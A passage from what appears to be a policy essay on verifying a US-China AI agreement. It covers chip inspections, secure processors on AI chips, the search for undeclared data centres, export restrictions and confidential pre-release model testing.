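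Checks on chips and data centres don't require anyone to speak against their own government. An inspector can count chips in Inner Mongolia as easily as in Texas if both governments allow it. Both would worry about what else the inspector might see, but managed access could reduce that risk. Limits on the links between chips look especially promising because checking them would reveal very little, as with the sensor at the Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty.

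A more advanced device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with what the operator has declared. Repeating part of a declared training run would also show whether the results match, but this needs a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". They also doubt that power readings alone would catch a government that was trying to disguise its work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the devices and the features inside chips until researchers have made substantial progress.

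Even good devices only check the computing that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared chips as a separate task, and openness helps more with that search. In the United States, a large data centre needs permits and power contracts, and neighbours complain to local newspapers about the noise. Hiding one on a military base would avoid some of this exposure. In China, officials can hide both the permits and the complaints, so foreign governments would depend more on satellites, spies and chip records.

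Chip records may become less useful over time. Tracking works because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most are in the United States or friendly countries. In November 2026 the American government further restricted China's access to these chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own supply. The restrictions make a large secret training run harder for China now. But if they speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry, more of China's compute will come from factories whose output only Beijing can count, and an agreement would need inspectors in those factories too.

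The planned exchanges on testing could let the two governments practice on smaller problems. If they ever promised to test models before release, each would need to know that the model the other tested was the one it later used. A protected area inside a chip can run a test that both sides have approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government.
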